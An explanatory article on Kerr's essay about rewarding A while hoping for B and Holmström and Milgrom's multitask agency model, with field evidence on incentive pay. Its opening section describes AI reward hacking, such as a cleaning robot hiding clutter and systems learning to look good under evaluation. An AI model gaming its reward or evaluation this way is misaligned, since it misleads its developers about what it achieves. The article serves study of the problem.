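# Holmström and Milgrom's multitask agency model and Kerr's essay "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B"

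## Kerr's 1975 essay: rewarding one behaviour while hoping for another

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a 1975 essay by the American management scholar Steven Kerr in the *Academy of Management Journal*, describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour but want another. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published their multitask agency model, an economic theory, in 1991. Both works concern jobs with several parts where the reward depends on only some of them. Kerr argued from cases, while Holmström and Milgrom showed mathematically how such a reward draws effort away from the unrewarded parts, and why an employer may then do better with a weak reward or none. Artificial intelligence researchers cite both works as forerunners of research on systems that learn to score well without doing what their designers intended.

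Most of the vocabulary comes from economics. The *principal*, such as an employer, wants work done and sets the reward. The *agent* does the work and responds to the reward; in AI, the agent is the system in training. The reward depends on a *performance measure*, an observed signal such as units produced or a test score. When the principal cannot observe what it values, the measure is a *proxy* for it, as when a firm counts complaints because it cannot directly check accuracy. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) attributes the law to a work by Goodhart from 1975, the same year as Kerr's essay.

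*Reward hacking* means that an AI system scores well on its specified reward while failing at what its designers intended. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and so might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), typically a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, and the system later learns to look good under evaluation. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) treat all reward hacking as an instance of the 1991 model. They define it as the AI failing to fulfil "the principal's objectives", where "principal" is the economists' word.

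### The thesis and three cases

Kerr began from a premise he thought hardly controversial. Most organisms, including monkeys and rats, find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". How far this goes depends on how attractive the reward is. Twenty years later, Kerr revised the essay for the *Academy of Management Executive* under the same title, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). He kept the premise word for word, along with most of the examples.

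Kerr used "reward" to mean much more than pay. One of his examples compares American soldiers in two wars. A soldier in the Second World War wanted to go home and could do so once the war was won, so obeying a dangerous order helped him as well as the army. A soldier in Vietnam went home when his tour of duty ended, regardless of how the war was going, and if he mutinied he was more likely to be given a rest than to be punished. Kerr thought these rewards explained the difference in obedience better than patriotism did.

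Universities are the plainest case. Society hopes that professors will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research. Prizes for good teaching go to few people and bring little money, and bad teaching seldom has consequences, whereas failure to publish does. A rival university can also read a professor's publications, while good teaching is hard to document elsewhere. Professors with limited time therefore have reason to favour research over teaching, to their students' detriment. Kerr thought students were in much the same position. Graduate schools, employers and parents look at grades, which are a proxy for knowledge, so students have reason to consult a fraternity's file of old examinations or buy a term paper. Kerr inferred the neglect of teaching from the incentives and offered no figures on how professors divide their time or how much teaching suffers. The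 example has persuaded readers largely because so many of them have worked in universities.

The polluting firm is an invented example with some arithmetic in it. The president of "XYZ Corporation" can spend $11 million on equipment that will stop the plant from poisoning fish in the river next door. The alternative is to do nothing and break the law. In that event there is a one-in-ten chance that the authorities catch the firm, which must then pay a $1 million fine and buy the equipment anyway. The expected cost of breaking the law is

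0.1 × ($1 million + $11 million) = $1.2 million,

about a ninth of the cost of obeying it. One can turn the sum round to see how badly the penalty falls short. With detection at one in ten, the fine would have to reach $99 million before a firm that cared only about expected cost became indifferent. With the fine at $1 million, the chance of detection would have to be eleven in twelve. Kerr noted besides that creditors and stockholders judge the president on matters that have nothing to do with fish. There is no faulty proxy here, as there is with grades. The law penalises exactly the conduct that society dislikes, and simply sets the price too low.

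Kerr also describes a flawed measure of accuracy in the group health claims division of a large insurance company in the eastern United States. The firm wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it gauged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This count caught underpayments, which policyholders complained about loudly, but missed overpayments, because people who received too much generally kept quiet. Physicians' statements often left it unclear which of two procedures the surgeon had performed, and each carried a different benefit. A clerk could write and ask, but letters took time, and the firm also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

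In the division's annual raises, an "outstanding" worker received 5 percent, and each section could have at most two of these. Nearly everyone else was rated "above average" and received 4 percent. Workers whose negligence might have cost them their jobs elsewhere received 3 percent. A year of hard work therefore earned one extra percentage point, as did avoiding gross error. But anyone who was absent or late three times within six months lost the entire raise. In Kerr's phrase, the firm was hoping for performance and rewarding attendance.

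The company did not reliably get even attendance, because the rule counted absences and ignored their length. Ten days away counted as one absence, the same as two days. A worker with two absences who expected a third did best to extend the second until the first was more than six months old. Lost salary eventually drove younger staff back to work, but employees with twenty years' service did not face this pressure because they drew tax-free sickness benefits of 90 percent of normal salary.

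Kerr changed his mind, or at least his wording, about how the raises affected overpayment. In 1975 he presented them as limiting it, because with one point at stake, clerks had little reason to care about the error count and tended to ignore the pay-out rule. In 1995 he wrote that the same raises made the situation "even worse", although the passage still ends with employees ignoring the rule. The earlier version is more coherent, because a bad measure does little harm when hardly anything depends on it. Holmström and Milgrom proved this point in their 1991 model.

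### The manufacturer's survey

One part of the 1975 article looks like conventional social science. In interviews, managers at a Midwestern manufacturer of industrial goods complained of caution and flattery among junior staff. Kerr gave employees an anonymous questionnaire that described various actions and asked them to rate the probable response to each, from one (strong disapproval) to seven (strong approval).

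One of the actions was being a "yes man" who always agrees with the boss. In the company's Division A, roughly a third of employees in the lower and middle job levels expected approval for it, while the great majority at the top levels expected disapproval. Kerr concluded that the managers were complaining about behaviour that their own subordinates believed would be rewarded.

The figures are weak evidence. A third is some way short of a majority. The scale measured the approval people expected, not how they behaved or whether flatterers got raises and promotions. The groups at the top were tiny, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages a great deal. It is also unclear whether the top group had the better view, because senior people are the ones being flattered and few of them would like to think that flattery works.

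Kerr was not much attached to the survey. In the postscript to the 1995 version, he recalled that two reviewers had disagreed over the manuscript, though both disliked its tone, and that the journal's editor, Jack Miner, had to break the tie. As part of the compromise, Kerr added "a bit of the great academic cure-all, data". The essay's force comes from its cases, which illustrate a mechanism but don't establish how common or harmful it is.

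### Causes and remedies

Kerr put forward four causes. The first is that managers are fascinated by "objective" criteria and look for simple, quantifiable standards, which may work in predictable parts of an organisation but elsewhere turn a means into an end. The second is that they overemphasise highly visible behaviour. Anyone can see a basket scored, but the pass that led to it is not recorded in the statistics. Kerr's medical example also illustrates this cause. A doctor who sends a sick patient home risks guilt, embarrassment and a malpractice suit, whereas one who tells a healthy person that they are ill will probably gain a steady customer, so doctors make the second mistake too readily.

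The third cause is hypocrisy. Sometimes the rewarder is getting what it wants and only claims to want something else. Kerr suspected this of the manufacturer's managers, who said they disliked flattery, and of the politicians who left the penalties for pollution unchanged. Lastly, a rewarder may put morality or equity ahead of efficiency. Fixed tours of duty in Vietnam spread the danger over more people, and someone might think that fair even if soldiers would have fought harder had they been kept in combat until the war ended.

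Kerr remarked in 1975 that people reward something they do not want only when they rely on objective criteria or focus on visible behaviour. This narrows his thesis considerably. A hypocrite is satisfied with the results, and a government that gives up some efficiency for fairness has made a deliberate trade. Folly in the strict sense is therefore a failure of measurement, and economists took up this part of his argument. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, describe the whole multitask literature as a response to the incentive problem Kerr raised.

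Kerr considered three remedies: an organisation could select only people whose goals already match its own, use training and socialisation to change people's goals, or alter the reward system. He doubted that selection would work because reviews of selection techniques gave little reason to think employers could identify such people. Research on training was thinner, and he found it no more encouraging. Both doubts concern people who arrive with their own goals, which is not quite the position of an AI system. To illustrate the remaining option, changing the rewards, he supposed that XYZ's president had to choose between buying the equipment and an even chance of five years in jail.

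Kerr advised managers who complain about their workers' motivation to first find out which behaviour the organisation currently rewards. He thought the answer would probably surprise them. He did not claim that formal rewards explain everything people do. Some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about doing the job well, whatever the incentives. In such cases, he thought, the organisation is merely "a fortunate bystander".

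### The 1995 update and the replies

Kerr revised the essay just after taking charge of management development at General Electric, and the new version addresses managers more directly. He cut the example of the polluting firm, the survey figures, the remedies of selection and training, and the remark that set two of the causes apart from the others. He replaced them with new cases and a table of common follies, such as hoping for teamwork while rewarding individual effort, or hoping for candour while rewarding good news "whether it's true or not".

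The most striking of these comes from Broward County, Florida, where three court-appointed experts examined each elderly or disabled person whose competency was in question. A psychiatrist earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 (95 percent) ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fee schedule is hard to defend. But Kerr gave no rate for a county with flat fees, and families may mostly bring such proceedings when incapacity is already fairly clear, so the 95 percent figure by itself cannot show how many verdicts resulted from the fees.

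A year before the update, Boettger and Greer (1994) argued in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that much of what Kerr called folly is good sense. Organisations often have to serve contradictory goals, and a reward system that looks inconsistent may be how they manage it. In one example, a police department's official culture is about fighting crime, but much of the work citizens need from it resembles social work. Rewarding only what fits the official goal would harm both the force and the public. Similarly, cleaning up the environment in Eastern Europe might require temporary support for a badly polluting factory. They also argue that no reward system can reconcile the two demands on an employee in a matrix organisation, who answers both for a product and for a function such as engineering.

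Boettger and Greer's reply does fit some of Kerr's cases. A university wants both research and teaching, and the insurance company wanted its claims paid quickly as well as correctly. In the police example, the organisation says one thing, needs another, and rewards what it needs, which looks like what Kerr classed as hypocrisy, but without his disapproval. The same defence could be made of his cases of misplaced equity. The reply is therefore strongest where Kerr had already partly conceded the point in 1975. It is much weaker for errors of measurement. The insurer served no second goal by counting underpayments and missing overpayments, and it is hard to think of conflicting goals that the absence rule reconciled. The reply applies to the polluting firm only if someone set the fine low deliberately, for example to keep plants open.

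The deeper disagreement is over whether organisations should rely on rewards or on people's own judgement. Kerr ended the 1975 essay with a phrase from an account of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner: where reinforcement is sufficient, "no one needs goodness". Boettger and Greer found this demeaning as well as impossible, and wanted organisations to teach people to handle conflicting demands. Their proposal depends on training working, and Kerr had considered and dropped training as a remedy. His update does not answer them.

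Other critics have been more troubled by how readers have used the essay. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter on management control, criticises accounting research for reducing the "reward system" to incentive pay and treating measurement plus reward as enough to produce the behaviour an organisation wants. Kerr's own examples give little support to that reading, since prestige, fear of a lawsuit or the chance to go home motivates the people in them as often as pay does.

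Rewarding everything that matters can also cause problems. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated organisations whose members pursued several weakly correlated goals at once. Almost any change improved one measure and worsened another, so the simulated employees could find no change that was better on every measure and kept doing what they were already doing. Performance recovered when management gave them a single goal, gave different departments different goals, or changed the goal from time to time, and even goals that nobody was pursuing at that moment benefited. These results suggest that it can be sensible to reward only A while hoping for B as well. But they depend heavily on the assumption that people cannot trade one goal off against another, since employees who could add all the goals together would have no reason to get stuck.

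## The 1991 model: how paying for measured work draws effort from the rest

### The puzzle of the fixed wage

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) arrived at the measurement failures Kerr had described, starting from a puzzle in economics and without citing him. The economic theory of incentives then dealt mostly with an agent who has one task. Tying pay to output makes such an agent work harder but also exposes him to bad luck, so the employer has to balance greater effort against greater risk. According to this theory, workers whose output is easy to measure and who respond strongly to money should receive substantial performance pay. Yet employment contracts very often specify a *fixed wage*, which does not depend on measured performance.

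The economist Robert Gibbons wrote in *Incentives in Organizations* (1998) that models of this kind "sharpen Kerr's argument". In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001), he said he was embarrassed that the older theory "cannot even express Kerr's title". In that theory a single quantity, output, stands for everything the principal cares about apart from wages, so there is no separate B to hope for while rewarding A.

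Holmström and Milgrom's main illustration was a controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing, and thought a fixed wage would be better. The supporters reasoned as if teaching were one task, and the 1991 model shows when the opponents are right.

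### The model

Suppose an agent has two tasks and puts effort t₁ into one and t₂ into the other. Together these efforts bring the principal a benefit B(t₁, t₂) and cost the agent C(t₁, t₂), a private cost in money terms. The principal cannot see either effort. She sees only a signal of the first,

x = t₁ + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². For a teacher, t₁ might be drilling basic skills and t₂ teaching pupils to think, with x as the test score. Pay is a linear function of the signal, αx + β. Here β is a salary and α is the *incentive strength*, or how much the reward rises with each unit of measured performance. A fixed wage means α = 0.

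The agent dislikes risk, to a degree r. With the utility function that Holmström and Milgrom chose, an uncertain income is worth its average minus ½rα²σ², so stronger incentives and noisier measures both make the job less attractive. Wages pass from one party to the other and cancel out when one adds their positions together. What remains is the *joint surplus*:

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

The salary β only determines how the two parties divide this sum. Both can therefore gain from choosing the α that maximizes it, given that the agent chooses his efforts after learning α.

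Linear pay has a justification beyond simplicity. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, if she has already reached the target or can't reach it, she will try to push sales into the next month. A constant commission rate gives her no reason to do this. He and Milgrom showed in 1987 that if an agent can adjust his effort continuously and watch his results accumulate, then under certain assumptions the best contract is linear in the final total.

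With only one task, the best incentive strength is B′/(1 + rσ²C″), where B′ is the value of a little more effort and C″ is the rate at which effort becomes harder. If the measure is perfect (σ² = 0), the agent should receive the full value of what he adds, but this changes when there is a second task.

### The two-task rule

B₁ is the benefit of slightly more effort on task 1, and C₁ is the cost of that effort to the agent. B₂ and C₂ are the same for task 2. C₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of one task rises when the agent does more of the other. The agent works at task 1 until another unit costs him as much as it earns, so C₁ = α. Task 2 earns him nothing, so he stops where C₂ = 0.

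Now let the principal raise α a little. The agent does more of task 1. To keep C₂ at zero, he must change t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂ for every extra unit of t₁. Each of those units brings the principal B₁ and costs the agent α. It also changes the benefit from task 2 by −B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. To obtain one more unit of t₁, the principal has to raise α by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and doing so adds rσ²α times that amount to the cost of risk. At the best α these gains and losses balance, which gives

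α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The numerator is the value of another unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator adjusts for risk and grows when the agent is more risk-averse, the measure is noisier, or effort responds less to pay. Because the denominator is never below one, it can shrink α towards zero but cannot reverse its sign.

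Whether α should be high, low or negative therefore depends mainly on C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes in the agent's cost function, so doing more of one makes the other costlier, as when both take up the same hours. Rewarding task 1 then draws effort away from task 2, which is called *effort substitution*, and the best α falls. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements. For example, if preparing pupils for a test makes it easier to teach them to reason, their teacher should receive a larger reward for test scores than the scores alone would justify. If C₁₂ is zero, the one-task rule applies.

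These are complementarities in the agent's cost. Basic skills and reasoning may well reinforce each other in a pupil's mind, but that complementarity is in B, and the rule has no term for it. The danger of a bonus therefore depends on how the tasks interact in the agent's cost, not on whether their outcomes go well together.

A principal can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. If nobody can measure the task, only the second method is available. If a poor measure exists, the principal should generally use both. Holmström explains this with a salesperson who affects both the quantity sold, which the firm measures perfectly, and the firm's reputation, which it measures badly. Suppose the commission on quantity equals its full value. Lowering the commission slightly sacrifices almost no profit from sales, because quantity is already at its best level,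 and the benefit to reputation outweighs that loss. Some reduction is therefore worthwhile, even though the firm measures quantity perfectly.

### A worked example

Let the agent's cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3t₁ − 3t₂.

The last two terms mean that he enjoys some work, and the term ½t₁t₂ makes the tasks substitutes, with C₁₂ = ½. Let the benefit be B = t₁ + B₂·t₂, so that a unit of measured work is worth 1 and a unit of unmeasured work is worth B₂. Assume that the measure is perfect, with σ² = 0. Solving C₁ = α and C₂ = 0 gives

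t₁ = 2 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 2 − 2α/3.

On a fixed wage, the agent puts 2 units into each task. Every increase in α raises measured effort and lowers unmeasured effort by half as much. The rule reduces to α = 1 − B₂/2.

| Value of unmeasured work (B₂) | Best α | Joint surplus at best α | Joint surplus at α = 0 | Joint surplus at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.17 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 11.33 |
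| 3 | −0.5 | 14.17 | 14 | 12.67 |

Under the one-task rule, α would be 1 in every row, because measured work is worth 1 and the measure has no noise. In the middle row, moving from a fixed wage to α = 1 raises measured effort by two-thirds, from 2 to 3.33, but lowers unmeasured effort from 2 to 1.33. The principal's total benefit stays at 6 because the loss on the second task cancels the gain on the first. The agent works harder and divides his effort less evenly, so his cost rises by 0.67 and joint surplus falls by the same amount, from 12 to 11.33.

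The fixed wage is the best available contract, but a principal who could dictate both efforts would do better. That principal would ask for 2 units of measured work and 4 of unmeasured work, for a surplus of 14, which no bonus on task 1 can achieve.

When B₂ = 3, the principal would like to charge the agent for measured output, even though she values it. Holmström and Milgrom offer a reason such contracts are rare. If the agent can lower his measured performance at no cost to himself, he earns more by doing so when α is negative. The best workable contract is then a fixed wage, even if the principal can perfectly measure a desirable activity.

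Noise in the measure lowers the best α only if α would otherwise be above zero. With B₂ = 1, the best α is 0.5 without noise and about 0.29 when rσ² = 1. With B₂ = 2, it is zero no matter how noisy the measure is.

### The home contractor

The best-known result in the 1991 article, Proposition 1, concerns a builder remodelling a house. Delays are common and can badly disrupt a household, and the owner could write a bonus for punctuality into the contract. Commercial construction contracts often contain such clauses, but home remodelling contracts seldom do. Holmström and Milgrom argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, whereas homeowners care about other parts of the job, such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which they cannot measure for a contract.

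The proposition depends on three conditions. First, the builder will willingly do some work without incentive pay. Second, an hour of care and an hour spent on punctuality are perfect substitutes to him, so how burdensome he finds the work depends only on his total hours. Third, without any care the job is worth nothing to the owner, however promptly the builder finishes.

Under a fixed wage, the builder works as many hours as he is willing to without extra pay. He does not mind how he divides them between care and punctuality, so the owner can choose the most valuable division. Suppose she adds a bonus for punctuality. An hour of care takes the same effort as an hour spent hurrying the job along, but only the second earns a bonus, so he spends every hour on punctuality and the job becomes worthless. Penalising punctuality also leaves the owner worse off than under the fixed wage, because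 the builder ignores the schedule altogether and works fewer hours. The best bonus rate, α, is therefore zero. This holds even if the builder does not mind risk.

All three conditions matter. If the builder disliked every minute of work, he would do none for a fixed wage. If each task became more tiring the longer he spent on it, a small bonus would move only some of his effort, as in the worked example, and might pay for itself. And if a careless job finished on time still had considerable value, the owner might prefer a strong bonus and accept the carelessness. The model also makes a less obvious assumption, which I expect to fail most often in practice, that a builder with no financial preference does what the owner asks.

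Because the tasks are perfect substitutes, even the smallest bonus makes the agent stop taking care altogether. This matches Kerr's premise that people pursue rewarded activities almost to the exclusion of others. It is an extreme case in the 1991 model, and the neglect is only partial when tasks are weaker substitutes. Holmström and Milgrom also acknowledge that the clauses may be missing for another reason, which is that homeowners often change the design along the way, and this would make an agreed completion date meaningless.

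### Ownership, rules and job design

Besides setting pay, the principal can influence effort by choosing who owns the equipment. Consider a worker who produces goods on a machine whose loss of value is hard to assess. If the firm owns the machine, paying by output encourages the worker to abuse it, so under conditions much like those of Proposition 1 the best employment contract is a fixed wage. If the worker owns it, as an independent contractor, he has a strong reason to look after it and might even use it too cautiously, so his pay must depend strongly on output to balance production against care. But he also bears the risk of changes in the machine's value. Independent contracting is therefore better when risk aversion and noise are low, and employment is better when they are high. Holmström and Milgrom thought this fitted evidence on sales forces and fast-food franchises.

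An employer can also bar outside activities, such as personal calls or selling another firm's products. Suppose she can forbid a private activity but cannot limit the time it takes. She should allow it only if an average hour the agent spends on it is worth more than an hour of work for her. The agent spends less time on private activities when α is high, because work then pays him more. For example, let t hours of a private activity be worth 2√t to him and an hour of work for the employer be worth 1. He continues until the last private hour is worth α, at which point the average private hour is worth 2α. The employer should therefore permit the activity if α is above one half and ban it otherwise. On this view, much bureaucracy is a sensible response to poor measurement, because rules can limit private activities when incentive pay is too weak to do so.

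Separating the tasks removes the conflict. Holmström and Milgrom show that a firm with two workers and many small tasks should never make both workers responsible for the same task, because both would then bear its risk. One worker should do the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should do those that are hard to measure, with weaker incentives and less strenuous work. This holds even if the two workers start out identical. Holmström mentions a proposal for schools in which some teachers would specialise in social and other "soft" skills and have no responsibility for narrow test results. Separating tasks helps less in a factory, where the same worker can always work faster by neglecting detail.

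Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, suggest choosing a different kind of agent. They consider a manager who divides resources between a well-measured goal and a poorly measured one, a decision the firm cannot split between two people. They find that the firm should hire someone who cares more about the poorly measured goal than the firm itself does. It can then reward the well-measured goal strongly and rely on the manager's own preferences to prevent neglect of the other. This might explain why companies that profess environmental aims hire chief executives who share them but tie little pay to environmental results, a practice in which Kerr would have seen folly or hypocrisy. The remedy requires the firm to know what candidates care about, and Kerr doubted that employers could find this out.

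### Badly aligned measures

A measure can also fail in ways other than effort substitution. At about the same time as Holmström and Milgrom, the economist George Baker studied agents who know more than the principal about the circumstances of their work. A measure may follow true value on average but depart from it in particular situations. The agent will then work hardest in situations where effort raises the measure most, even though effort may add more value in others.

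Gibbons gives a simple version with two actions, a₁ and a₂, and an agent who does not mind risk. The actions contribute f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to what the principal values and g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ to the measure, plus noise in each case. The agent's cost is ½a₁² + ½a₂², so neither action makes the other harder. He chooses a₁ = αg₁ and a₂ = αg₂, and the best incentive strength is

α = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²).

This equals the length of f divided by the length of g, times the cosine of the angle between them. The ratio of lengths corrects for scale, since a measure that is easier to raise should carry a smaller bonus per unit. The cosine captures alignment, and is one when the measure weights the two actions in the same proportions as the principal does, and zero when the measure rewards only what she does not value.

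Suppose that only the first action has value but both actions raise the measure equally, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The best α is ½, which yields a joint surplus of ¼. A principal who could dictate the actions would achieve ½. At α = 1 the agent does the right amount of useful work but an equal amount of useless work, and the total cost of effort equals the benefit, leaving a surplus of zero.

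Holmström interprets the useless action as manipulation. His example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts counted as sales but earned the bank only about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. This manipulation could do harm even if no one neglected other duties, whereas the harm in the builder's case depends on such neglect.

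Baker's later work also shows that a performance measure should be judged by the actions it induces once pay depends on it, rather than by how closely it correlates with what the principal wants. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price. The two may correlate closely because the business cycle moves both, yet a manager whose pay depends on earnings still has reason to ignore the long run.

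Weak incentives can therefore be best even when the agent is not risk-averse, as Holmström and Milgrom noted of their own model. The textbook solution for a risk-neutral agent is to charge him a fixed fee and let him keep everything he produces. That requires a reliable record of the value he produces, which the principal lacks.

### Holmström and Milgrom's caveats

Holmström and Milgrom acknowledged that their model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where profits build up through steady effort, and that they stretched it further because it was so easy to use. They wrote that their treatment of job design "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". It assumes that tasks are tiny, that employers can group them at will and that errors in measuring them are independent. If one source of luck affects several tasks, dividing those tasks between workers lets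 the employer compare their results and filter out some of the luck, which may justify a different grouping. Most of the propositions also treat all tasks as equally good substitutes, although the two-task rule shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

A fixed wage in the model also comes without career incentives, whereas in most workplaces a salaried employee may still hope for promotion. Holmström observes that career incentives can be strong enough to replace bonuses and can distort effort in much the same way, because some achievements are more visible to superiors than others. Basing promotion on seniority is one way to weaken these incentives. Little of the salary of Kerr's professors is set by a formula, but their careers still depend on publications, so setting α to zero in the contract would not by itself lead them to put more effort into teaching.

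## What happened when workers, teachers and doctors were paid by the measure

### Sales forces and franchises

The first evidence for the multitask model came from the contracts that firms choose. In the 1980s Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied makers of electronic components, many of which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The employees drew fixed wages and could sell only their employer's goods, while the representatives earned only commission and could also sell other manufacturers' goods. Holmström and Milgrom reported that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it seemed to measure each salesperson's sales. Anderson also found that firms tended to use employees where work other than selling, such as promoting a new product, mattered more.

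The fast-food industry showed a similar split. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Although the restaurants were otherwise much alike, a franchisee paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive. Holmström and Milgrom explain the difference by ownership, as with the worker and his machine, since only the franchisee owns the long-run value of the business.

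These patterns fit the theory but don't test it. Nobody observed whether salespeople on commission neglected customers' goodwill, or whether a bonus would have led salaried managers to let a restaurant run down. The older one-task theory also predicts weak incentives where performance is hard to measure, because noise makes a commission risky, so the main sales-force finding fits both theories. The finding about non-selling work distinguishes between them better. But Holmström and Milgrom themselves offered another explanation for the sales-force evidence, that firms hire employees so they can forbid them to sell competing products. In 1994 they also built a version of their model to explain these findings, so the findings are not an independent check on it.

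A proper test changes the pay and then examines the work that the pay doesn't reward. It may reveal any of three unwanted responses: workers may neglect unmeasured work (effort substitution), coach to the measure by raising it through effort that adds little to what the principal values, or falsify it. Coaching and falsification resemble the useless second action in Gibbons's example.

### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

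The experiment closest to the model took place in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they inspected no more than 5 percent of the goods and did not record who had made the faulty ones. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to a worker. After a baseline period, each worker spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and another with only a letter encouraging her to work hard. The bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay. The researchers randomized the order of the two rounds.

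Output was 16 percent higher with the bonus than with the letter alone, but defects also rose. Workers made 0.9 percent of the possible errors in the baseline period, 1.2 percent after the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 percent relative to the letter, but that figure is hard to interpret. Their regression uses logarithms, and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so they had to add a tiny number to every rate before taking its logarithm. The raw averages imply an increase of about a third, which is only marginally significant. Quality fell by either measure, but workers still produced more good units. Whether the bonus was profitable depends on how much a defective clock costs the firm.

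Nearly all of this happened in factories that normally paid a fixed hourly wage. There the bonus raised output by 29 percent compared with the letter and roughly doubled the defect rate. In factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4 percent and defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues kept this contrast in the version they published in 2018. They attribute it to piece-rate workers already producing close to their limit. That is plausible, but the researchers did not assign base pay at random. It depended on the factory, and workers' tasks also differed between factories.

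The letter promised no money, yet it raised output by about 9 percent over the baseline. When Hong and colleagues compared each worker with her own earlier record, they found no significant increase in defects. These workers could evidently produce somewhat more without the carelessness that appeared when they were paid extra for quantity alone.

### When someone may be checking

Most earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues argue that this is because workers in those studies knew someone could see the quality of their work, even if it earned no bonus. Two of them, Tanjim Hossain and John List, had previously tried a quantity bonus in one of the Fujian factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and quality held up. In a study by the economist Edward Lazear, workers earned a piece rate for fitting car windscreens but had to redo any faulty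 installation at their own cost.

When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid its referees to submit their reports before a deadline, the reports arrived much sooner. The referees cut back only on the work they did anonymously. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

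Findings like these leave the logic of the 1991 model intact but narrow the range of jobs it applies to. A worker whose boss can see shoddy work has a reason to avoid it even if her contract doesn't reward quality. Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that workers on a piece rate produced better work than those on a flat wage, which is harder to reconcile with the model. Perhaps workers assume that an employer who pays by the piece is also likely to check quality.

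### Rewarded and unrewarded medical care

In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays general practices for meeting set standards of care. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, compared care under the scheme with what earlier trends predicted. According to Medical Xpress' *Study raises concern over 'unintended consequences' of GP reward scheme* (2011), rewarded care improved significantly in the first year and then levelled off. Unrewarded care followed its earlier trend at first, but by the third year it was significantly worse than predicted, possibly because practices concentrated on the patients who brought in rewards.

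Doran and colleagues describe the harm as small. Unrewarded care improved substantially between 2001 and 2007, but by less than forecast, so the finding of harm depends on the forecast being right. Improvement usually slows as fewer patients remain to be reached, with or without a bonus, and anyone who extends an early trend too far will mistake the slowdown for neglect.

The evidence that the payments steer doctors' attention is firmer. The scheme stopped paying for certain health checks on people with serious mental illness and later resumed. The cohort study *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found that checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use fell immediately when payment stopped and rose immediately when it resumed. A comparison group makes other causes unlikely. Years of payment had not made the checks a habit that continued without it. Uptake was high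 among patients with long-term physical conditions such as diabetes, which the researchers attributed to doctors monitoring them more closely.

### Coaching in Kenya

Kenyan teachers who were offered prizes for exam results responded mainly by coaching pupils for the exams. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered the prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools it had picked at random from a group of 100. The prizes, such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary. They went to every upper-grade teacher in the schools with the best or most improved results in the district exams. Pupils who missed an exam were assigned a very low score, so that schools would not gain by encouraging weak pupils to leave.

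Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, found that by the second year the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that determined the prizes. About two-thirds of this gain came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exams. Pupils who sat them scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher, but the gain was close to zero on a separate exam that did not affect the prizes. Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, as in the other schools, and assigned no more homework. They did hold more exam-preparation sessions, in which they told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions where they had to supply the answer. The prize schools' advantage on the formula was gone the year after the prizes ended.

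Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils' reports did not support this. This is another reason to be cautious about evidence like Kerr's survey.

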